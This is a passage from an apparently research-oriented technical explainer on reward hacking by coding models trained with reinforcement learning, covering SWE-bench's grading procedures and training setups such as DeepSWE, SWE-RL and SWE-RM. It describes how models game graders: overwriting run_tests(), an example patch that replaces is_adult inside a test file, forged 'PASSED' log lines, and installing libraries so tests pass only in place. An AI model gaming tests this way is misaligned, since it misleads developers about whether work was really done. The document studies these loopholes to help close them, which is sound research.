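Wu and Tang tried to reduce hacking without using examples of hacking code. They wrote pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts or doing a job properly, found the direction in the model's activations that separated the two, and lowered the reward for answers that scored high on it. In the better of two versions, the hacking rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% for Llama. Phi-4-mini's LeetCode score recovered to 12.0%, still below the 15.2% it reached without the loophole.

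*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) extends this work to three environments, two of which do not involve code, and trains its monitors on data from outside them. This is closer to the situation of a developer who does not know in advance which loophole a model will find. Closing the loophole is simpler when the developer knows about it, since the grader could keep `run_tests()` in another process.

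### A study that found much less hacking

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found in *Investigating reward hacking* that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour very slowly, if at all. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem had a faulty grader that supplied the reward and a secure one for comparison. A program counted as a possible hack if it passed the faulty grader and failed the secure one.

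A later EleutherAI report lists the faults. Some graders let a program pass by exiting early or changing how equality worked. Others left the expected answers in a readable file, or in variables that the program could find by inspecting the code that called it. The easiest to fool accepted any program with a particular phrase in a comment. Each problem description contained a hint about the fault, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message.

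EleutherAI mainly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the training settings and the mix of exploits. In some runs, it also gave the model feedback and another attempt. The models learned to hack at a useful rate only when the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run without that instruction, the gap between the two graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks behind that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty grader's tests had missed.

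The group then fine-tuned models to imitate examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen models are slow to develop a general tendency to hack.

That cannot be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite `run_tests()` within 100 steps. Other results don't support a simple ranking of model families either. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models on 70,000 synthetic documents, many of them imitation articles, that described three exploits. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, without mentioning the exploits in the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers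 described the exploits in the prompt and told the models not to use them, models from both families learned to hack.

The number of different loopholes probably matters more. In the `run_tests()` experiment, one trick worked on all 992 training problems. EleutherAI's 750 problems included an average of fewer than 30 for each exploit type, so each exploit the model learned worked on only a small part of the training set. However, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments with loopholes, and both models reliably learned to hack. The behaviour also carried over to environments with a different structure.

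Some loopholes are also easier to find by accident. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. A model may define a test function simply because programmers often do, but it is unlikely to search the variables of the code that called its program. Later work by EleutherAI gives some support to this explanation. As GPT-OSS 20B learned exploits through fine-tuning, EleutherAI searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words for 62.5% of 56 successful exploits at an early checkpoint, but for only 16.7% of 192 later. The early exploits looked accidental, and deliberate ones became common only as training continued.

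The best-tested explanation is that models turn to hacking when solving problems honestly brings too little reward. Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step while leaving the loophole unchanged. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to overwriting the tests. When they used easier problems instead, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, although the weaker Llama model still did. Golechha and colleagues also got more consistent hacking after moving to harder problems. EleutherAI's models were larger than Qwen3-4B, and their reward rose much faster than their apparent hacking, so they may have gotten enough reward without the loophole. A faulty grader could therefore look safe while a model trains on problems it can solve, then be hacked once the developer makes the problems harder.

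## SWE-bench makes the answer a change to a repository, 2023 to 2024

In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Chicago asked models to repair existing software instead of writing single programs. Models submitted patches, which could include edits to tests, so how a grader handled test files now mattered even when the model only wrote text. The researchers built the benchmark to measure finished models, but developers later used the same kind of task, graded in much the same way, to train new ones.

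### From a pull request to a task

On GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. The project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Many pull requests include tests for the new behaviour.

Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed a test file. They linked pull requests to issues by looking for phrases such as "fixes #24", and identified test files by looking for words such as "test" in the file path. They used the same path rule to split each pull request into two patches, one with the changes to test files and one with all other changes.

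| Part of the task | Where it comes from | Does the model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base commit | The project just before the pull request | Yes, in whole or in part |
| Problem statement | The text of the linked issues | Yes |
| Reference patch | The pull request's changes outside the test files | No |
| Test patch | The pull request's changes to test files | No |
| Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists | Test runs before and after the reference patch | No |

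To build the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists, the researchers installed the project at the base commit, applied the test patch and ran the test files it changed. They then added the reference patch, ran the same files again and compared the two runs. They left tests that failed after the reference patch off both lists, since no one could expect a model to do better than the original programmer.

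SWE-bench discarded a candidate if it did not install or run, if no test went from failing to passing, or if the first run produced an error about a missing name. Such an error often means that the tests call a function the pull request introduced, and a model reading only the issue could not guess the function's name.

| Project | Pull requests collected | Candidates | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
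| Django, for building websites | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 |
| SymPy, for algebra | 11,928 | 1,897 | 386 |
| Flask, for small websites | 2,434 | 107 | 11 |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 |

About one pull request in forty became a task, and 37% of the tasks came from Django. The median reference patch edits one function and about 15 lines in a project of nearly 1,900 files and 400,000 lines.

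The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a single test determines whether a patch resolves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests all come from the files that the test patch changed, so the project's other tests don't affect the score.

The faulty `is_adult` function could become a task of this kind. Suppose that at the base commit the project's test file checks only a forty-year-old:

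```python
# test_ages.py
from ages import is_adult

def test_forty():
    assert is_adult(40)
```

A user reports that `is_adult(18)` returns `False`. A programmer submits a pull request that corrects the comparison and adds `test_eighteen` to the test file. The reference patch contains only the correction:

```diff
--- a/ages.py
+++ b/ages.py
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
 def is_adult(age):
-    return age > 18
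+    return age >= 18
```

The test patch contains `test_eighteen`, the only fail-to-pass test. The only pass-to-pass test is `test_forty`.

### Hidden tests in an open repository

A model working on SWE-bench cannot edit the versions of the tests that decide its score, because it starts from the base commit, before the test patch is applied. In the example, it can read and change `test_forty`, but `test_eighteen` does not yet exist. Sometimes the test patch changes an existing test instead of adding one, and the model then sees the old version.

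A model with access to the repository can still change everything already in it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on new models, reproduces the set-up script for one Django task. The script copies the whole repository with its history, so later commits may remain reachable. It then gives every user of the container permission to write to every file and resets the project to the base commit. The model can therefore edit the existing tests and the test runner's configuration files as well as the code with the bug.

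The first models to attempt the benchmark had no such access. They received the issue, some source files and an example patch, and replied with their own patch, without being able to open other files or run code. A keyword search called BM25 chose the files. In almost half of the tasks, with a limit of 27,000 tokens, it found none of the files that the reference patch changed.

Anthropic's Claude 2 did best in the original comparison, resolving 1.96% of the issues. It resolved 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the reference patch changed, and 5.9% when they also cut most of the irrelevant code from those files. It did worse when given more text from the keyword search, even though the extra text was more likely to include the right files. Formatting was also a problem, and only 43% of its patches could be applied to the repository. The model had to write each patch without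 seeing any of its effects.

Jimenez and colleagues also trained models on 19,000 issues from 37 other projects, along with the pull requests that fixed them. They did not require the pull requests to include tests, so the models learned by imitating human patches. Training on test results would have required usable tests for every task.

### The test patch first, the model's patch second

The 2023 paper describes the grading of a submission in seven steps:

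1. Discard any changes to the repository and return it to the base commit.
2. Activate the Python environment for that version of the project.
3. Install the project.
4. Apply the test patch.
5. Apply the model's patch.
6. If step 5 fails, try to repair the model's patch by removing surplus context lines and recalculating its line numbers, then apply it again.
7. Run the test files named in the test patch and save what they print.

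The grader then converted the printed output into a list of test names and results. A submission succeeded only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test was listed as passed.

Steps 4 and 5 gave the model's patch the last word. A submission that edited a test file could change it after the grader had put the deciding tests there. The model could not see those tests, but it didn't always need to. It could submit this patch for the `is_adult` task:

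```diff
--- a/test_ages.py
+++ b/test_ages.py
@@ -1,4 +1,5 @@
 from ages import is_adult
+is_adult = lambda age: True
 
 def test_forty():
     assert is_adult(40)
```

Within the test file, the added line replaces the imported function with one that returns `True` for any age. The grader has already added `test_eighteen` further down the same file. That test now calls the replacement and passes, while `ages.py` still has its bug.

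This order could also hurt honest submissions. A model might correct the comparison and add its own test at the end of `test_ages.py`. The test patch has already added lines there, so the end of the file no longer matches the surrounding lines recorded in the model's patch. Unless the repair in step 6 succeeds, the patch does not apply and the correct solution scores zero.

The chance to tamper with tests probably had little effect on the 2023 scores. When the researchers supplied the files to edit, they chose the ones in the reference patch, which by construction contains no test files. The models' patches also rarely changed more than one file. A log dated 31 March 2024 in the documentation for SWE-agent, a program that lets a model work inside a repository, shows that its grading script still applied the test patch before the model's patch, with the two entries 16 milliseconds apart.

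### The model's patch first, the test files restored

In June 2024, SWE-bench moved its grading into containers. A submission still consists of a task identifier, the model's name and a patch as a text string. The example in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* is a real one-line fix to SymPy that makes a function catch one more kind of error.

In SWE-bench's current code, the grader creates a new container from the task's stored image and copies the patch into it. It tries up to four commands to apply the patch, from a strict one to one that tolerates mismatched surrounding lines, and cleans the repository before each retry. It then copies in and runs the evaluation script, which applies the test patch. According to a comment in the code, a log without the usual markers around the test output means the test patch did not apply.

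The script also has to undo any changes the model's patch made to the test files. A May 2025 version by the engineer tadamcz, in *Epoch AI implementation of SWE-Bench*, uses Git to restore each file that the test patch modifies to its state at the base commit. It then applies the test patch and runs the tests.

Write s₀ for the repository at the base commit, t for the test patch, p for the model's patch and F for the existing files that t modifies. The 2023 procedure ran the tests on

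(s₀ + t) + p,

while the later procedure runs them on

restore_F(s₀ + p) + t.

In the later formula, restoring F undoes p's changes to those files before t adds the deciding tests. The changes p made to other files must stay in place because they include the repair, but they may also include edits to configuration files that control the tests.

| The model's patch | Test patch first | Model's patch first, then restored test files |
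|---|---|---|
| Writes `>=` in `ages.py` | 1 | 1 |
| Replaces `is_adult` inside `test_ages.py` | 1 | 0 |
| Writes `>=` and adds a test at the end of `test_ages.py` | 0, unless step 6 repairs the patch | 1 |
| Makes `is_adult` always return `True` in `ages.py` | 1 | 1 |

Reversing the order without also restoring the files would not have been enough. The line that replaces `is_adult` is near the top of the test file, and the test patch adds `test_eighteen` at the bottom, so the patch would apply cleanly and leave the replacement in place. The last row of the table shows the familiar problem of weak tests, which neither procedure addresses.

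Restoring the test files discards the model's own tests without penalising it for writing them. This suits the benchmark because every task comes from a pull request in which a human programmer also changed the tests. A rule that rejected any patch touching a test file would reject patches that change code and tests together, as programmers normally do.

### Reading the result from a log

The grader gets test results only from the text printed during the run. The evaluation script prints one marker before the tests and another after them. The grader saves all the output and passes the text between the markers to a parser, which extracts each test's name and result. Projects format their output differently, so SWE-bench has more than fifty parsers for its various benchmarks.

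For the example, a simplified log might contain:

```text
PASSED test_ages.py::test_forty
FAILED test_ages.py::test_eighteen
```

The parser turns these lines into a table of test names and results. The grader looks up the names on the two lists and finds that `test_eighteen` failed, so the submission fails.

Some formats require more guesswork. Maven, a tool that builds and tests Java programs, does not print the names of tests that pass. The Maven parser takes each test's name from the command that started it and pairs the names, in order, with the "BUILD SUCCESS" and "BUILD FAILURE" lines. If a parser finds no results between the markers, the grader runs the parser on the whole log, because some systems print results out of order.

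Because a patch can forge "PASSED" lines, the grader also checks the log against the exit code of the test command. It has to save that code separately, because the script ends by resetting the test files again and would otherwise return the exit code of the reset. When a script lacks the expected end marker, the grader uses only the log.

The rules for unusual results also affect the score. The 2023 procedure treated anything other than a pass as a failure. The current code accepts a skipped pass-to-pass test because a skip does not show that the patch broke anything. But some tests skip themselves when a feature is unavailable, so a patch that disabled the feature could go undetected. tadamcz's version requires the exact word "PASSED" for every listed test, so it would reject a run with a skipped test. It also does not check the exit code of the test command, so the result depends only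 on the printed log.

Stored results can also mislead, because the grader saves each verdict under the names of the run and the task. SWE-bench warns users that if they submit a different patch under the same run name, the grader returns the old verdict without running any tests.

### SWE-agent and the workspace

The SWE-agent scaffold changed how models produced their patches by giving them a command line and tools for finding, viewing and editing files. In the settings that Epoch AI later used, the viewer showed 100 lines at a time, and the model could scroll, jump to a line, search a directory, replace text or run any shell command.

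On the `is_adult` task, an agent might open `ages.py`, call `is_adult(18)` and get `False`, change the comparison, and call the function again. It might then run the existing tests and write a new one. Each action changes the workspace or returns information about it. A model that writes one patch from a prompt cannot take these intermediate steps.

The scaffold can also use Git to compare the edited repository with the base commit, so the model no longer has to write line numbers and context in the exact patch format. In a sample run in the documentation, a version of GPT-4 Turbo produced patches for 36 of 37 tasks; 34 of them applied and 5 resolved their issues. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote patches without tools, only 27% of its submissions applied. The sample is small and comes from different projects, so the comparison is better evidence about formatting than about skill at repairing software.

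SWE-agent's documentation describes two steps. The agent takes an issue and produces a patch, then a separate script grades the patch. This is clean-copy grading, but the patch now comes from a workspace the agent changed over many steps.

An agent also has more reason to edit test files than a model that only writes a patch. It may edit a test to understand a failure, write a script to reproduce the bug, or change an assertion that appears wrong. If the scaffold collects every change to the repository, all of these changes enter the patch. With the 2023 order, a leftover edit to a test file could change the verdict or prevent the patch from applying, even if the edit wasn't meant to influence the grade.

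### SWE-bench Verified

The automatic selection had also left in some tasks with issues too vague to act on, and others with tests that required details the issue never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 developers to check tasks by hand, which produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, in 2024. According to the *SWE-bench Verified* page from Harbor, which packages the set for running agents, the developers checked that the issue was clear, the tests were correct and the task was solvable. Overly strict tests reject patches that deserve to pass, which is the opposite problem from tampering.

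Wrong patches could still pass because the grader leaves out some of each project's test files. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the test files on patches from three agent systems that the grader had accepted on SWE-bench Verified. On average 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the systems' scores by 4.5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests that would pass with one patch and fail with another, and used them to compare the successful submissions with the reference patches. The two behaved differently in 29.6% of cases. A difference is not always an error, because an issue can often be resolved in several ways. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. They estimate that the faults together raised reported scores by about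 six percentage points.

One of the wrong patches concerned a SymPy function that creates points in a plane. With automatic evaluation switched off, the function rejected valid points because it mistook their coordinates for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The function then accepted valid points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which the reference patch still rejected. The agent had changed only source code, so restoring the test files could not have caught the error.

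### The same tasks graded in place

Laboratories can grade the same benchmark differently. tadamcz's version for Epoch AI takes its tasks from SWE-bench Verified but runs the evaluation script in the container where the agent worked, instead of moving the patch to a fresh one. The agent has a shell and SWE-agent's tools, but no internet access. When it finishes, it calls a submission tool that takes no arguments. According to the prompt, if the agent runs out of tokens first, the repository's final state becomes its answer. The program also saves a patch for the record.

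This is in-place grading with some of the test files restored. It defeats the edit to `test_ages.py`, because Git restores that file before adding `test_eighteen`. The rest of the workspace stays as the agent left it, including the installed packages and the copies of Git and pytest that the script calls. Suppose a project fails because of a bug in a library it uses, and the issue calls for a workaround in the project. An agent could instead install a newer version of the library in the container and leave the repository unchanged. The tests would pass in place but fail in a fresh container with the old library.

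The script also leaves a gap for test files that do not yet exist. It restores only files that the test patch modifies, and a file that the patch creates has no earlier version to restore. If the agent has already made a file with the same path, Git will not apply the test patch. The script does not stop at errors, so it then runs the agent's file. To exploit this, the agent would have to guess both the path and the names of the hidden tests. An agent that chose the same path by chance would more likely fail, since its file would lack the expected tests.

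The code can also export the saved patches to SWE-bench's own grader. Running both graders compares testing the patch alone with testing the workspace the agent changed. If a patch passes in the agent's workspace but fails in a fresh container, the cause may be an unreliable test, a difference between the two graders' rules, or something the agent left in its workspace.

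## Reinforcement learning inside the repository, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench's training issues came without environments for running the projects' tests. Developers who wanted to use such issues for reinforcement learning could either score a new patch by how closely it resembled the human one or reinstall thousands of old versions of the projects so that their tests would run again.

### Scoring a patch by resemblance

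Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, avoided running the projects. They cloned 4.6 million repositories, matched them with GitHub's public record of events from 2015 to August 2024, and filtered the data to about 11 million pull requests, excluding every repository in SWE-bench. From these they selected pull requests that fixed a reported bug. Each prompt contains the issue, the full text of the files the programmer changed, and some related files the programmer did not change. In earlier experiments without the extra files, the model had learned to edit every file it saw.

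The model reasons in text and then writes its edits, which the grader converts into a patch. An answer in the wrong format gets −1, and any other answer gets a similarity score between 0 and 1 from `SequenceMatcher` in Python's standard library. `SequenceMatcher` finds matching runs of characters and divides twice their total length by the combined length of the two texts.

As with BLEU, a wrong answer can outscore a correct one. If the human patch adds `return age >= 18`, the wrong line `return age <= 18` scores 0.94 and the correct line `return not age < 18` scores 0.80. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage working solutions that look different from the human patch.

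This task is set in a repository, but the reward depends only on the model's answer. The model has no shell and cannot access the human patch, and no project code runs during training. Editing a test raises the reward only if the human programmer made a similar edit.

Wei and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which rewards each answer relative to others for the same problem. Training took 1,600 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 problems. The trained model resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, but to get that score it wrote 500 patches per issue and chose among them using tests it had also written.

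A simpler comparison gave each model the right files and let it write one patch. The original model resolved 5.4% of issues, a version trained to imitate worked examples resolved 29.6%, and the reinforcement-learning version resolved 34.8%. Only 12.2% of the original model's answers had the right format, so the gain of about five points over imitation is a better measure of what the reward added than the gain over the original model. A stricter reward, which gave 1 only for an exact copy of the human patch, still averaged close to zero when training ended because the model almost never produced one.

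### Building repositories that run

For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 Python repositories but built working environments for only 11 of those repositories, which gave them 2,438 tasks. The work took about 200 hours of the researchers' time and 10,000 hours of processor time. The container images, the stored files from which containers start, fill 6 terabytes.

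Pan and colleagues used the tests to choose examples for imitation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks as agents, and the researchers kept 491 rollouts that passed. Training Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on these raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%. Further training on examples that the trained model generated itself in the same scaffold did not help.

This method is simpler than reinforcement learning but depends on the grader in much the same way. Each rollout effectively has a weight of 1 or 0, so one that passed because the agent edited a test would enter the training set with the same weight as a real repair.

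Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built more tasks by starting from commits, many of which have no linked issue. They used a commit's own tests where it had them and otherwise generated fail-to-pass tests automatically. A language model then wrote the issue text from the code change and the failing tests. This produced 8,135 tasks, of which 4,578 came from repositories outside SWE-bench. Invented issues worked about as well as real ones, with models trained on 400 rollouts of each kind scoring 27.8% and 28.0% respectively.

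Jain and colleagues also trained a model to imitate 3,321 passing rollouts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it reached 34.4%. Other groups then used Jain and colleagues' tasks for reinforcement learning.

### One reward after dozens of steps

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks using only reinforcement learning. The agent could run shell commands, search, edit files and submit. After each rollout, the grader ran selected fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests and gave a reward of 1 if they all passed within five minutes and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench's limit is 30 minutes, so a correct but slow repair that would pass the benchmark could receive no reward in training.

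The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% over 200 training steps, and reached 59% when other models and generated tests helped choose among 16 attempts at each issue. *VERLTOOL* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained the smaller Qwen3-8B on R2E-Gym tasks with GRPO and a similar reward, which required the agent to end its rollout normally and pass every test. The model's score rose from 10.4% to 19.5%.

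In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) at the cloud company Nebius filtered SWE-rebench, a collection of 21,336 Python tasks, down to 7,249. The tasks they removed included those whose tests required the agent to guess a name and those whose tests gave inconsistent results over 50 runs.

Qwen2.5-72B first attempted each task ten times, then trained on 6,548 of its own passing rollouts. This raised its score from 11.4% to 20.5%, largely by teaching it to format commands properly. Reinforcement learning with DAPO then raised the score to 39.0%. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, drops rollouts that carry no learning signal, such as those in a group where every reward is the same.

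The Nebius reward also had a length penalty. Write r for the test result (1 or 0), n for the number of steps and N for the maximum number of steps. From ten steps onwards, the reward was

R = r − (n − 10)/(N − 10).

In the first stage of training, N was 40, so a success after 25 steps earned 0.5 and a success after 40 steps earned 0, the same as a quick failure. The second stage raised N to 80, which reduced the penalty. If a grader accepted edited tests, a penalty like this would make tampering more attractive, since rewriting an assertion often takes fewer steps than finding a bug.

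A higher score on SWE-bench Verified shows that an agent got better at repairing software, but not that it deserved every reward in training. Together AI, for example, passed its agent's final patches to SWE-bench's official grader. If the agent had learned to edit tests during training, that habit would probably have lowered its score.

### A learned score beside the tests

Tests give all passing rollouts the same reward and all failing rollouts zero, regardless of how a rollout passed or how close it came to passing. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) added a finer signal from a reward model, a separate language model trained to read a rollout and answer YES if the agent resolved the issue or NO if it did not. The rollout's score s is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

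| Result of the rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Resolved the issue, according to the tests | 1 + s |
| Did not resolve it | s |
| Did not finish | s − 0.5 |

Shum and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO, another algorithm that compares rollouts in groups. The model reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it was trained on test results alone. When it was trained on the learned score alone, it improved quickly at first but did less well later in training.

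Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally good at choosing the best of several rollouts. One was worse at separating successes from failures overall, and its scores matched the real success rates poorly. Training with that model became unstable and collapsed.

A reward model that reads the whole rollout could detect an edited test, but its score cannot outweigh the test result in the combined reward. A failing rollout earns at most 1 and a passing one at least 1, so an agent that passes by tampering never earns less than one that fails honestly. Shum and colleagues also took the labels for their reward model from test results. If those results had included successful tampering, the model would have learned to score it highly. Jain and colleagues found that the agent's stated thoughts can also influence the scores of such models, which should depend on the patch.

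### Where the deciding tests were

Whether an agent could have earned its reward by tampering depends on whether the tests that determined the reward were in its workspace, where the grader ran them, and which files the grader restored before running them. A dash in the table means that the main description of the training setup doesn't specify that detail.

| System | Training data | Method | SWE-bench Verified | Deciding tests during the rollout | Grading | Files restored |
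|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RL | Bug fixes chosen from 11 million pull requests | GRPO with similarity reward | 41.0%, choosing from 500 patches | None | Compares two patches as text | None needed |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 tasks | Imitation of 491 passing rollouts | 7.0% → 20.6% | — | — | — |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 tasks | Imitation of 3,321 passing rollouts | 7.0% → 34.4% | — | — | — |
| DeepSWE | About 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks | GRPO variant, reward 1 or 0 | 23% → 42.2% | — | — | — |
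| Nebius agent | 7,249 SWE-rebench tasks | Imitation, then DAPO with reward 1 or 0 and length penalty | 11.4% → 39.0% | Stored in a separate test patch | Tests the extracted patch on another platform | — |
| VerlTool | R2E-Gym tasks | GRPO, reward 1 or 0 | 10.4% → 19.5% | — | — | — |
| SWE-RM | Reward model trained on rollouts from several task collections | GSPO with tests and learned score | 54.8%, against 51.8% with tests alone | — | — | — |

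The dashes leave open whether these systems graded in place or in a new container. Together AI describes running the test suite "on top of the LLM's modified code", which could mean either. Jiang and colleagues ran each task in R2E-Gym's own container image and allowed 300 seconds for computing the reward, but these details don't show whether the tests ran in the agent's container or a new one.

The Nebius description is the most informative. According to a demonstration in the first stage's prompt, the `submit` command uses `git diff` to collect the agent's changes. Agents worked on one computing platform and a second one evaluated their patches, so the setup amounts to clean-copy grading.

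The prompt also forbids the agent from modifying existing tests or adding new ones, warning that doing so would cause an error in the evaluation system. It tells the agent to ignore existing tests that fail only because they need updating. These instructions suggest that the grader supplied its own tests, but Golubev and colleagues do not name any files that the grader restored. An instruction also protects tests less well than a grader that discards the agent's edits, since Golechha and colleagues' models learned exploits that the prompt had forbidden.

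One of the Nebius tasks uses a single test to decide the reward. It concerns a bug in DeepChem, a chemistry library, in which a dataset reported its old size after a user had changed its contents. The test is a fail-to-pass test in a file that the test patch creates. The task has no pass-to-pass tests, so an agent could break the rest of the library and still earn the full reward.

### The pull of in-place grading

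Task collections have become much larger than SWE-Gym. SWE-smith used language models to insert bugs into working projects and produced 50,000 tasks. SWE-rebench V2, a 2026 successor to the collection that Nebius used, has more than 32,000 ready-to-run tasks in 20 programming languages. SWE-Universe, which Alibaba's Qwen Team released the same year, has about 808,000 environments built from pull requests.

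At this scale, storing containers becomes a major expense. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts SWE-Gym's storage at 2.5 gigabytes per task. At that rate, SWE-Universe would need about two petabytes. Developers save space by letting many tasks share one image, which is how SWE-smith fits its 50,000 tasks into 295 gigabytes.

Clean-copy grading needs a second container for every rollout, though both containers can start from the same stored image. Yuan and colleagues measured about 90 seconds to prepare a container, in rollouts that took about 355 seconds in total. If the second container took as long to prepare as the first, and nothing else ran in the meantime, clean-copy grading would lengthen each rollout by about a quarter.

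Starting more containers also strains a part of the system that already tends to fail. Each DeepSWE training step used 512 containers at once, for eight rollouts on each of 64 tasks. With several experiments running, the load crashed the program that managed the containers, and the developers had to spread the work over a cluster. Jiang and colleagues found that reading and writing files while containers started was their main bottleneck. Grading in place avoids a second round of container starts at every training step.

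Yuan and colleagues reduced the time and storage needed by doing without containers. Their system gives each rollout a private directory and uses Linux features to hide everything outside it. Preparation took about 24 seconds, and the environments for SWE-smith fitted into 13.5 gigabytes. Results after training were similar. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.8% to 12.4% with containers and from 7.0% to 11.8% without them.

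Environments that take fewer resources to create also make it easier to create a fresh copy for grading. However, the private directories in this system share some Python installations, which have to be read-only, or one agent could change the Python that runs another agent's tests.

Some tests need software that the agent built or installed during the rollout. Pandas, a data-analysis library that supplies nearly a third of SWE-Gym's tasks, contains code that must be compiled before the library can run. The agent may have already compiled it, but a patch contains only source text, so a clean copy has to compile it again. The Nebius prompt also allows an agent to install missing packages so that it can run the existing tests, and a clean copy would lack them.

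Other tasks produce results that don't fit in a patch. Shum and colleagues also evaluated their models on Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. A task might require a running web server or a repaired database, so the grader has to inspect the machine the agent worked on. The grader can still add its own tests after the agent has finished, but they run on software that the agent was free to replace.

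### How one reward reaches every command

Whichever grader is used, the training algorithm must determine which of the agent's actions contributed to the reward, which is called the credit assignment problem. A single program is one action, but a repository rollout may contain dozens of commands, and most of the systems above give the whole rollout a single result.

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, a number that indicates how strongly to reinforce the rollout:

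Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ,

where Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, R̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The algorithm applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote in that rollout, but not to the output of its tools. A search that led nowhere receives as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug.

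Suppose eight agents attempt the `is_adult` task in a workspace that contains the test that determines their reward. Two of them correct the comparison, one leaves the bug and edits the test, and five fail. With in-place grading, three agents earn a reward of 1, so the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. If the grader restores the test file first, only two earn 1, so the average falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.433.

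| Rollouts | Advantage, in-place grading | Advantage, tests restored |
|---|---|---|
| Two real fixes | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| One edited test | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Five failures | −0.77 | −0.58 |

In-place grading reinforces the tampering as strongly as each real fix. Restoring the test before grading discourages the tampering and reinforces the real fixes more strongly, because their rewards are then further above the group's average.

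The restored grader scores the tampering rollout the same as an honest failure, so it discourages tampering no more than it discourages a bad guess. If an agent fixes the bug and edits the test in the same rollout, every command gets +1.73, including the unnecessary edit. Training could therefore preserve a habit of editing tests that has no effect under this grader but would increase reward under a weaker one. Similarly, screening in the `run_tests()` experiment kept correct answers that also overwrote the tests.

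In-place grading does the most damage on tasks that the model cannot solve. If one agent edits the test and the other seven fail, its rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, about twice as much as before. If the tests are restored before grading, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common on hard tasks. When Together AI tried training on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, often no rollout in a group succeeded. This is consistent with Wu and Tang's finding that models returned to overwriting tests sooner when they had fewer correct answers to learn from.

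Other formulas change the size of these numbers more than their sign. Together AI compared each rollout with the average of the others and did not divide by the standard deviation. With this formula, in the group with two real fixes, the rollout that edited the test would get +0.71 with in-place grading and −0.29 with the tests restored.

Adding a learned score, as in SWE-RM, would reduce the problem. Suppose the reward model gives the real fixes 0.9, the edited test 0.1 and the failures 0.2. With in-place grading and GRPO's formula, the advantages become +1.59 for the real fixes, +0.50 for the edited test and −0.73 for the failures. The model would learn more from the real fixes than from the edited test, but it would still learn to edit the test.

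Giving every command in a rollout the same reward causes problems even without tampering. Together AI worried about agents that find a correct repair within ten steps and then change unrelated files until they run out of time. If the tests still pass, training reinforces the aimless edits along with the repair. Together AI therefore excluded from the update any rollout that reached the limit on tokens, steps or time. Golubev and colleagues advise caution about this exclusion, because many of their overlong rollouts came from agents repeating themselves. Excluding those rollouts removes the penalty for looping, so the model may loop more often.

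### Credit for single steps

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, tried to find out which commands helped. Their final reward is a test verdict on the environment's last state, which matches the formula R = V(sₙ). To this they add a smaller reward for each step, based on how much the step changed a measure of progress. For repairs, the measure is

Φ = 0.05 · F + 0.2 · (p − 0.1 · B − 0.5 · b).

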